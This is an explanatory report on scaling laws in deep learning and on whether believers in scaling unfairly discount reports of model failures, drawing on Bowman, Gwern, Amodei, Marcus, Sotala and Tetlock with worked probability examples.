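# Do believers in scaling dismiss evidence of deep learning's limits?

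## What scaling is and what counts as evidence of a limit

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It underlies the chatbots and coding assistants that came into wide use in the 2020s. Developers have improved it largely by scaling, which means increasing the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. Meanwhile, other researchers have published failure reports, which are demonstrations that the systems of the time could not do something, often with a claim about why. Scaling proponents expect more scaling of current methods to remove most or all remaining limits. They tend to give failure reports little or no weight as evidence of a lasting limit, a practice called discounting in this report. Critics call discounting a bias that no evidence can correct, and note that many proponents work for, lead or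 have money in the organisations that build the systems. Defenders reply that reported failures have often gone away in the past. Judging between them requires knowing roughly how these systems are made and exactly what a scaling law predicts.

### How a language model comes about

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation before the next layer does the same. The parameters start out random. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop in which the network makes a prediction, a loss function scores how far off the prediction was, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower that score. The loop repeats until some stopping point. Engineers then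 measure the loss on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, because a network can do well on its training examples just by memorizing them.

A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The text needs no labels because the next token is always the right answer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Researchers report the average loss over every token in a text held out from training. Perplexity, a related measure, is the exponential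 of this average. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, believes that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training this predictor.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. It trains a model by rewarding outputs or actions that score well, such as a program that passes its tests, so that the model produces more like them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 all came from large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model.

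Inference computation is the computation a trained model does to answer a particular question. A model can use more of it, without changing its parameters, by writing out its reasoning steps before it answers. Many models also run inside a harness, which is software that supplies memory, tools and a way to act. "More computation" can therefore refer to different things, and when a model passes a test its predecessor failed, the two may differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference computation or harness.

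A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Pretraining data include much of the public internet, so they can contain benchmark questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score then overstates its ability. A report that publishes the exact questions one model failed can contribute to this problem, because those questions may enter the next model's training data. If the next model passes, its score alone does not show whether the limit has gone.

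### The scaling law

A scaling law is a measured power law that links a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its training computation. The best-known measurements for language come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose lead author is the same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded the loss on text they had set aside. For computation the relation is

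$$L \propto C^{-k}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computation that training used, and $k$ is a small positive constant. With plenty of data and a model of the right size for the budget, they put $k$ at about 0.05.

If a laboratory multiplies its training computation by ten, the loss falls to $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$ times its old value, a drop of about 11%. Another tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains, so a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss would take $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the computation, or about a million times as much. One can be impressed by how regular these gains are or by how much computation they require.

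Taken literally the formula would carry the loss to zero, which cannot happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and McCandlish's group saw no bend in the curve at the largest sizes they tried but wrote that it must flatten eventually. Later versions add a floor:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$$

In this formula, only the part of the loss above $L_{\infty}$ shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase, and the best-fitting exponent is no longer the simpler formula's 0.05. OpenAI used a curve of this shape to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code that it had kept out of training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the engineers made the forecast shortly after the run began, using smaller models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and that the forecast was very accurate.

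That is an impressive result for a formula with three fitted constants, but the formula is still an empirical regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes the scaling law as a local empirical model and warns that different experimental conditions give different slopes. Better methods can also reach the same loss with less computation. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) changed only the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and found that a standard, carefully tuned alternative needed up to 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss. So when a laboratory's new model has a lower loss, more computation may account for only part of the improvement.

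### Lower loss and new abilities

The scaling law predicts a model's error on text, called its loss, but not which abilities appear or at what size. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore separate a weak scaling hypothesis, about loss, from a strong one, about abilities.

A model can have a low loss and still score poorly on a benchmark, partly because the loss is an average over every token, while some benchmarks mark only final answers. If a model writes out a page of algebra and gets one sign wrong in the third line, the average loss over the page hardly changes, but the final answer is wrong.

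Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often falling loss brings smooth, predictable improvement on a task. They found it on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance stayed flat, jumped around, rose suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as models got larger, which is called inverse scaling. The 39% may not hold in other experiments. When they compared two studies that shared ten tasks, three of the ten showed different trends in each, apparently because of details such as how many answer choices the model saw.

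Loss is still related to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the mix of pretraining data stays the same, models that reach the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. The link weakens when models go through other stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 137, below o3, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper one.

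When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on the dangers of AI, said that no one had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Neither proponents nor critics of scaling can therefore infer from the loss curve whether a given failure will disappear with the next model or persist.

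### What a failure report can claim

Suppose researchers give a model the starting order of five cards and a list of swaps, and ask for the final order. The model does well with ten swaps but gets almost every problem wrong with two hundred. What have the researchers shown?

A failed test shows at least that the model fails now. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running the test again, and the result can be true and useful whatever happens later. A company about to rely on the model for that sort of task needs to know about the failure.

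A paper might go further and claim that systems of this kind fail at any feasible size. Establishing this requires results from models of several sizes, a trend that is flat or too slow to help, and an estimate of what a builder can afford. A trend can be misleading, though. Lourie and colleagues describe a set of yes-or-no reading questions, BoolQ, on which one group's models showed no improvement as their loss fell. Those models covered only a narrow range of loss, and the trend was clear in another group's models, which covered a wider range. What counts as feasible also changes with budgets and the efficiency of training methods.

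Authors might instead claim that systems of this kind fail in principle. That claim needs an argument, ideally a proof, rather than more test results. They could reason that a network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it produces a token, and that tracking the cards through a long enough list of swaps takes more steps than that. Such an argument may be sound for a network that must answer at once, but it does not cover the same network when it writes down the order of the cards after each swap, or when its harness lets it run a short program. Much of the disagreement over such claims is about what "of this kind" means, and neither side can settle a claim that leaves those words vague.

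These claims differ greatly in strength, and people on both sides switch between them. Someone can doubt that the systems fail in principle without denying that this one fails now. A person who says "yes, it got nearly all of them wrong, and I expect its successor to get them right" accepts the experiment's result and rejects only an inference from it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the experiment should move such a person. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the limit is lasting. If it is lasting, today's model is certain to fail. If it is temporary, today's model still has an 80% chance of failing, because nobody has fixed the problem yet. By Bayes' rule, the failure should raise her estimate from 20% to only about 24%. Now suppose the researchers instead test five models over a wide range of sizes and find no improvement. If she considers that result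 certain under a lasting limit but only 10% likely under a temporary one, her estimate should rise from 20% to about 71%. So she can be right to give little weight to a single failure, but she would be wrong to give as little to the flat trend. A result should count for more the less likely it would be if the limit were temporary.

### Ways to discount a failure report

People who discount a report do it on different grounds, and each ground commits them to something different.

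Believers in scaling may say that the test was faulty. This objection disputes the finding itself, and others can check it by auditing the test. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker can't score much above 93%, and most of what GPT-4.1 missed could come from bad questions. Even when the questions are sound, the scoring rule can be faulty. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic in the GPT family of models. Under a rule that gave credit only for a completely correct answer, the ability seemed to be missing in small models and to appear abruptly in large ones. When the experimenters instead counted how many tokens were wrong, the jump disappeared, revealing steady improvement that the strict rule had scored as zero.

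Believers in scaling may accept that a model has failed a test but forecast that the next one will pass. Such a forecast about MMLU in 2020, when GPT-3 had just scored 43.9%, would have come true within three years. But the scaling law does not predict particular abilities, so the person making the forecast needs other grounds, such as a rising trend on that task or a good record for similar predictions. The forecast also needs a date or a named model. Otherwise no result could count against it, because there is always a next model.

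Believers in scaling may also say that the missing ability does not matter, even if they accept that the failure is real and permanent. There can be good reasons for this view. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that tests built around human abilities are the right targets for language models at all. They regard reported IQ scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3 as effectively meaningless, because nobody has shown that the tests measure the same thing in models as in people. But the same doubt applies to successes, so it is inconsistent to celebrate a high score on a test and then call the test irrelevant when a model fails it. Whether a failure matters also depends on how the model is used. Losing track of five cards is harmless in a chatbot that drafts letters, but perhaps not in a system that keeps a warehouse in order.

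A single reply to a critic often mixes these grounds, so it helps to consider separately when it is reasonable to blame the test, when to expect the next model to do better, and when to say that the missing ability does not matter.

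## The case for discounting reports of failure

Scaling proponents argue mainly from history. Critics said neural networks would never do certain things, and the networks later did many of them. Proponents infer that the newest limit will probably be overcome too.

### What proponents have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the scaling hypothesis to the Council on Foreign Relations as the idea that relatively simple algorithms improve at cognitive tasks of every kind when trained with more computation and data. He stressed how unlikely this had seemed in 2019 and 2020.

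*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential defence by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, appeared in 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3, a model 117 times the size of GPT-2. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern wrote of the "blessings of scale", meaning that problems with small networks tend to vanish in large ones, and suggested that this happens because training tends to find the easiest way of lowering the loss first. For a small model with little data, that may mean storing particular sums. But no model has room for every sum on the internet, so with enough text and enough parameters the easiest way to predict the next digit becomes a general procedure for addition. If Gwern is right, a correct finding that a small model only memorizes may not hold for a larger one.

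Gwern did not treat this as a proof. For all anyone knew beforehand, the method might have needed more text than exists, or networks far too large to build, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what would happen where. Gwern criticized the experts of the mid-2010s for too readily assuming that the flaws they saw in the systems of the day were permanent. Gwern asked those who remained certain, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The question is fair, and proponents of scaling should answer it too.

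The most quoted slogan came two years later from Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind. A writer at The Next Web had dismissed Gato, a DeepMind model that could control a robot arm, write poetry and do hundreds of other tasks, as a neat bundle of narrow skills. De Freitas replied on Twitter in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same thread, he listed better memory, more efficient computation, faster sampling, more kinds of input and "innovative data" as problems that researchers still had to solve, so he wasn't calling only for bigger models.

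In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 paper *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalled that a few years earlier most people had thought essay writing, coding and hard mathematics lay behind "impenetrable walls". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes the lesson he drew from the previous decade, that "you should never bet against deep learning". He based his forecast on a roughly threefold yearly increase in training computation, a similar yearly gain from better algorithms, and a further gain from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can act.

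In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei described joining a speech recognition team at Baidu in late 2014 and noticing that the networks improved whenever the team made them larger and gave them more data. Experts said the field lacked the right algorithms, and at first he assumed they knew better. He then heard other objections, such as that networks could learn syntax but not meaning, or could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. Each time, researchers would "find a way around or scaling just is the way around". The current objections, he said, were that the data would run out and that models could not reason. Early in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he spoke of barriers "dissolving within the big blob of compute". He also granted that some barriers are real, naming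 the need for data and, possibly, continual learning, a model's ability to go on learning on the job.

Some laboratory heads claim less. In remarks that Business Insider quoted in December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said developers must push scaling to the maximum because it will at least be a key component of human-level AI, and might be the whole of it.

### The induction

People who discount reports of failure argue that critics have announced many limits of deep learning and that most of those were overcome within a few years. A newly announced limit resembles the earlier ones, they reason, so it will probably be overcome too. People can make this argument without understanding the new failure, so it is easy to apply, including carelessly.

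How probable is "probably"? The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. Suppose that $s$ out of $n$ past cases went a certain way, and that beforehand we had no idea of the underlying rate, so that we counted every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next case goes the same way is then

$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If critics had announced 20 limits and 17 had been overcome, to use invented numbers, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of overcoming the next one at 18/22, or about 82%. This is a little below the raw 85% because the rule pulls estimates from small samples towards one half.

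On these numbers, a new limit starts with an 18% chance of lasting. The earlier example started at a similar 20%, and a single failed test raised that only to about 24%. Someone who accepts these counts should therefore change their estimate only slightly after one report of failure, and the discounting that critics complain of would be justified.

The same invented counts give much weaker support to the belief that all remaining limits will fall. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next five limits all fall is

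$$\frac{18}{22}\times\frac{19}{23}\times\frac{20}{24}\times\frac{21}{25}\times\frac{22}{26} \approx 0.40$$

Each factor is slightly larger than the one before, because each success would raise the estimate, but the product is still only 40%. A proponent who is right to discount any particular report can therefore still be wrong to conclude that none of the reported limits will last.

### Old failures and newer models

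Another reason for discounting reports of failure concerns timing. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, objected that researchers on language systems often imply that the best systems are less capable than they are. He accepted that hype was a real problem but thought that this opposite error, which he called underclaiming, was one too.

Bowman's main example concerns SQuAD, a benchmark on which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could fool the leading systems, though not people, by adding distracting text to the passages. Bowman compared their results with scores that others had measured for later systems. The scores, out of 100, measure how much a system's answer overlaps with the correct one.

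| System | Year | Original SQuAD | Harder altered set | Easier altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder set, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. The distracting text still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet, so the weakness had halved. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general. Bowman quotes a 2020 paper that used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The systems that Jia and Liang tested predated modern pretraining. Because BERT and XLNet were pretrained and ReasoNet was not, the table cannot show the effect of size alone.

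The problem extended beyond one citation. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, released in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years.

Such a gap matters because the field was moving quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all reported limits are overcome within three years of the tested model's release. Then about half the limits in a set of papers with a three-year lag would already be gone from the best systems when the papers came out. A reader of the literature would also be comparing the successes of this year's models with the weaknesses of models from three years ago, and the old weaknesses might make the new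 successes look like flukes. Bowman gives the example of a test of commonsense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to, on which BERT did slightly worse than chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could have run most of their BERT experiments on DeBERTa with few changes.

Ten papers from one conference are a small sample, and when Bowman repeated the exercise on a conference later in 2021, the median lag was two years. Researchers also have decent reasons to study old models, since careful analysis takes time and they want to reproduce effects that others have found. The lag justifies doubt about whether a report describes current systems, but to show that the limit has gone, someone has to run the old test on a new model, as the blogger Scott Alexander later did with published lists of failures.

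Bowman also criticised adversarial collection, in which people write test questions while a model answers them, and the organisers keep the questions it gets wrong. That model will score zero on the finished test whatever its general ability, and very similar models will also score badly. Because careful people disagree about some questions, the same method could produce a test on which a competent person scored zero. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. A believer in scaling therefore has a sound reason to set aside a low score on such a test.

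However, Bowman saw no reason to believe that larger scale would satisfactorily solve the problem of social bias in language systems.

### Small gains and long tasks

Bowman's examples concern reports that had gone out of date. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave a reason to discount some reports about the newest models as well. In a task with many steps, a small error rate can compound until the model looks completely unable to do the task.

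Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that this probability never changes, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives the longest task the model can do at that rate:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is right 99% of the time on each step has even odds ($s = 0.5$) of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of finishing one of about 693 steps. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model can manage tasks ten times as long.

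Small errors alone could explain the earlier example of a model that can track five cards through ten swaps but not through two hundred. If it handles each swap correctly 98% of the time, it will complete ten swaps without error about 82% of the time and two hundred about 2% of the time. A researcher might well suspect that it never understood swapping. At 99.9% accuracy per swap, however, the same model would complete two hundred swaps 82% of the time. That improvement could come from greater reliability, without any other change in its grasp of the task.

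The formula also supports an argument against the proponents. A 50% success rate is no use to a business that needs the right answer. If it needs 99 successes in 100, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step can handle tasks of only about ten steps.

To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

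All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Over later turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. This is good evidence for the proponents, because a one-turn test would have shown almost no difference between a medium model and a large one. The evidence is limited because each family had at most four sizes, and Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law to so few.

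But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models were getting less accurate over time, and the experimenters traced part of the decline to what they call self-conditioning. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors, got worse as the experimenters added errors to it.

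Training models to reason before answering did cure it. Versions of Qwen3 trained this way through reinforcement learning stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add up even a handful of numbers, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

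A proponent who had predicted in general terms that the failure would go away would have been right, though a larger model was not what fixed it. The task is also artificial. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because an agent doing real work chooses among many actions and may be able to undo its mistakes.

### What the induction needs

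The count of fallen limits has to come from a fair sample. If people remember the limits that fell and forget the ones that nobody solved or tested again, the invented 17 out of 20 might be 20 out of 30, and Laplace's rule would then give 66% instead of 82%. The sample should also include proponents' forecasts. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted in 2022 that video generation would be the next limit to fall, and it did improve enormously. Gwern also predicted that scale would make image models robust against pictures altered to fool them, and that continual learning would simply emerge. In notes added in 2025, Gwern marked the robustness prediction as unproven, with the research abandoned, and the continual learning prediction as well supported but not yet in practical use.

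The argument also assumes that the new limit resembles the old ones and that whatever removed the old ones will keep working. Amodei acknowledges that little theory supports this assumption. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in an earlier interview that the success of scaling is "almost entirely an empirical fact", and he told Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" connects the next two years with the last ten. He conceded that models might stop improving for a reason nobody understands. His January 2026 prediction that AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, begins "If the exponential continues".

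Amodei says that researchers either found a way around an obstacle or scaled through it, and the difference matters here. If scaling removed most of the old limits, the induction depends on budgets and data continuing to grow. If workarounds removed them, it depends on researchers continuing to have good ideas, and there is no measured power law for that. Amodei would reply that his hypothesis always covered more than size. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he also listed the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training and a suitable objective, and he counts reinforcement learning as the same process with a new objective. Including these factors makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it also makes it harder to say what result would count against it.

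Computation, at least, cannot keep growing indefinitely at its recent rate. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He agrees that the tripling must end when the money runs out, and expects AI to reach the level of human experts before then.

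## The case that discounting is a bias

Critics of scaling can accept that models have overcome many reported limits. They object that when a new model passes a test, proponents take the result as support for scaling, but when it fails, proponents say that success is only a matter of time. Someone who reasons this way will grow more confident in scaling however the models perform.

### Passes that count and failures that don't

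The most persistent critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which use explicit rules, logic or program code. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) defend this approach against the idea that scaling alone is enough.

Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He recalled in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." In June 2024, Elon Musk was still circulating a meme that mocked the idea of a wall and, like Altman, was not engaging with the evidence.

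A later dispute produced more substantial replies. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that models trained to reason before answering broke down on larger versions of simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus collected the objections and granted that most had some truth in them. For example, the full solution for tall towers was longer than some models could write out. But models had also failed with eight discs, where the shortest solution takes 255 moves and fits easily. Other people objected that the lead author was an intern, or that a bigger model might do better. Marcus granted the second point but noted that one can say this of any failure. He also heard people say that the paper was wrong and that everyone already knew its conclusion, and one person said both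 within minutes.

Marcus is a party to the dispute and chose these examples himself. They are good evidence that some people scrutinise failures unfairly, but we can't infer from them how common this is among the people who build the models.

Probability theory makes the charge more exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that more scaling will remove most remaining limits. Before a test, a person's confidence in $H$ must equal the average of what it would be after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

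$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(H \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

So if a pass would raise her confidence, a failure has to lower it, though not necessarily by as much. Suppose she is 60% confident in $H$, and thinks that today's model has a 30% chance of passing a hard new test if $H$ is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A pass would raise her confidence to about 82%, while a failure would lower it only to about 54%. She can therefore reasonably give passes more weight than failures, as long as she gives failures some weight. Ten independent failures of this sort would lower her confidence from 60% to about 11%. Ten puzzles given to the same model are far from independent, so the real drop would be smaller, but someone who dismisses each failure separately never considers their combined effect.

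The two sides also often ask different questions. One correct proof shows that a model can prove a hard theorem, however many attempts failed, but a few failures may matter more than a thousand successes to a company deciding whether to leave the model in charge of its accounts. Marcus usually cares about reliability, while his opponents often care about what is possible at all. When OpenAI released a batch of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". The theorems are true whatever that rate is, but anyone who wants to predict how likely such a system is to solve the next problem needs to know it.

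### What a pass is worth

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether AI systems deserve the credit they get for passing tests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical patterns in its training data that lead to right answers for the wrong reasons. The same patterns hold in the test questions, so the network scores well, but it makes strange errors when conditions change.

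She thinks the names of benchmarks make this worse. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, such as "reading comprehension" or "language understanding". When a system beats the human score, newspapers report that computers read better than people, although the test covered only a narrow version of reading.

Mitchell also discusses what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any improvement on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison assumes that improvement on narrow tasks does not lead towards general intelligence, which is the point in dispute. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data could produce understanding.

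Critics can also argue by induction, using Mitchell's history of the field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Musk promised over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Mitchell finds that many such confident forecasts had not come true by the date given. This is compatible with the scaling proponents' finding that many reported limits were later overcome, because a limit can be overcome long after the date somebody promised. Simon was also talking about a different technology, so his mistake is weaker evidence about deep learning than Musk's.

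### Curing the symptom

In June 2022 Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models had overcome many of the failures that Marcus had published. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that some of the examples no longer caused errors and that the chance of a right answer on any given example had probably gone up. But he maintained that "the general problems have not" gone away, because the models still had no internal model of how the world works.

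On this view, the published examples are symptoms of an underlying fault. Training on more text can teach a model the answer to one question about physical objects without teaching it how objects behave. Contamination, where the published question itself ends up in the training data, could have the same effect. The model would then fail on the next question instead. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended Marcus along similar lines. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, he treats the examples as scientific probes and denies that Marcus has to rest his case on them as benchmarks or long-term bets.

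Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retried only the questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer model had started to get wrong. Retesting only the failures can greatly exaggerate improvement. Suppose a model answers partly at random and has a 70% chance of getting each question right. If someone asks it the questions it missed a second time, about 70% of the errors will appear to have been fixed, even though the model has not changed.

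The symptom argument is sound, but it is hard to say how anyone would find out that the underlying problem had been fixed. Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten because he also expected that people would always find failures. If Marcus and Davis tried 500 questions and the model answered 95% of them correctly, they would still have about 25 failures to publish. Marcus would win such a bet about almost any system, so his winning would be little evidence about whether the system has a model of the world.

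Marcus went further in his next reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, where he called the failures "evidence (not proof)" and put numbers on his views. He gave a 90% chance that the field would need a paradigm shift, compared with Alexander's 60%, and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would have to be part of the answer, compared with Alexander's 34%. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

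That is a proper test, but the promise holds only if GPT-10 is "just bigger", with "no extra bells and whistles". Developers have since added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, so probably no model will ever meet that condition. The condition fits Marcus's claim that scale alone would not be enough, but it also means he could be right about scale even if every limit he reported disappears.

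Kaj Sotala made the symptom argument in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, posted on LessWrong in April 2025. He gave several leading models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three grid and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves and lost track of pieces. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, when 15 were enough. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. He concluded that the models could not apply what they had learned to situations that differed from their training.

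Sotala then wrote that if a later model did all his tasks perfectly, "that will not update my position at all", since developers could easily train a model on them. Commenters soon reported that o4-mini had solved the sliding puzzle and that o1 and o3 had solved it by writing a search program, but under his rule these results didn't count.

A proponent of scaling may say that today's failure is no evidence about the next model. A critic may say that the underlying fault is still there even after a newer model succeeds. Both have a respectable reason for ignoring the result, but both are protecting a claim from the tests meant to check it. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos wrote about this difficulty in science generally. A critic who accuses proponents of holding a belief that no evidence could count against should be able to say what evidence would count against the belief that the fault is still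 there.

Sotala's rule does not break the probability formula above, because he would have counted a pass on the day he first tried the puzzle. A pass after publication counts for less because of possible contamination. New, unpublished puzzles of the same difficulty would avoid this problem. One person he quotes had written ten logic problems about two years earlier and decided to "freak out" when language models solved them. DeepSeek's model had solved two and o3-mini three.

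Sotala also said that a return to the rate at which scaling used to improve generalisation would change his mind. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the situation, but he lowered this to 30% at most after discussing it with commenters, so he handled evidence better in practice than his stated rule would suggest.

### How experts protect a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this sort of behaviour among experts on politics and economics. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes the forecasts he collected from several hundred of them over about two decades. He asked some of them in advance how much a given outcome ought to change their minds. When their forecasts came true, they mostly changed their minds in the direction they had said they should, but when their forecasts failed, they changed their minds much less than they had said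 they should and explained why the failure did not really count.

Tetlock called these explanations belief system defences. An expert whose forecast had failed might say that its conditions were never met, that the predicted event almost happened, that it was still coming and the forecast was "just off on timing", or that forecasting was pointless anyway. American liberals and conservatives alike failed to foresee how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would be, yet after the Cold War nearly all of them felt that events had proved them right.

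Any of these defences can be true. Predicted events do sometimes happen late, for example. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences selectively, since people whose forecasts succeed rarely volunteer that they were almost wrong.

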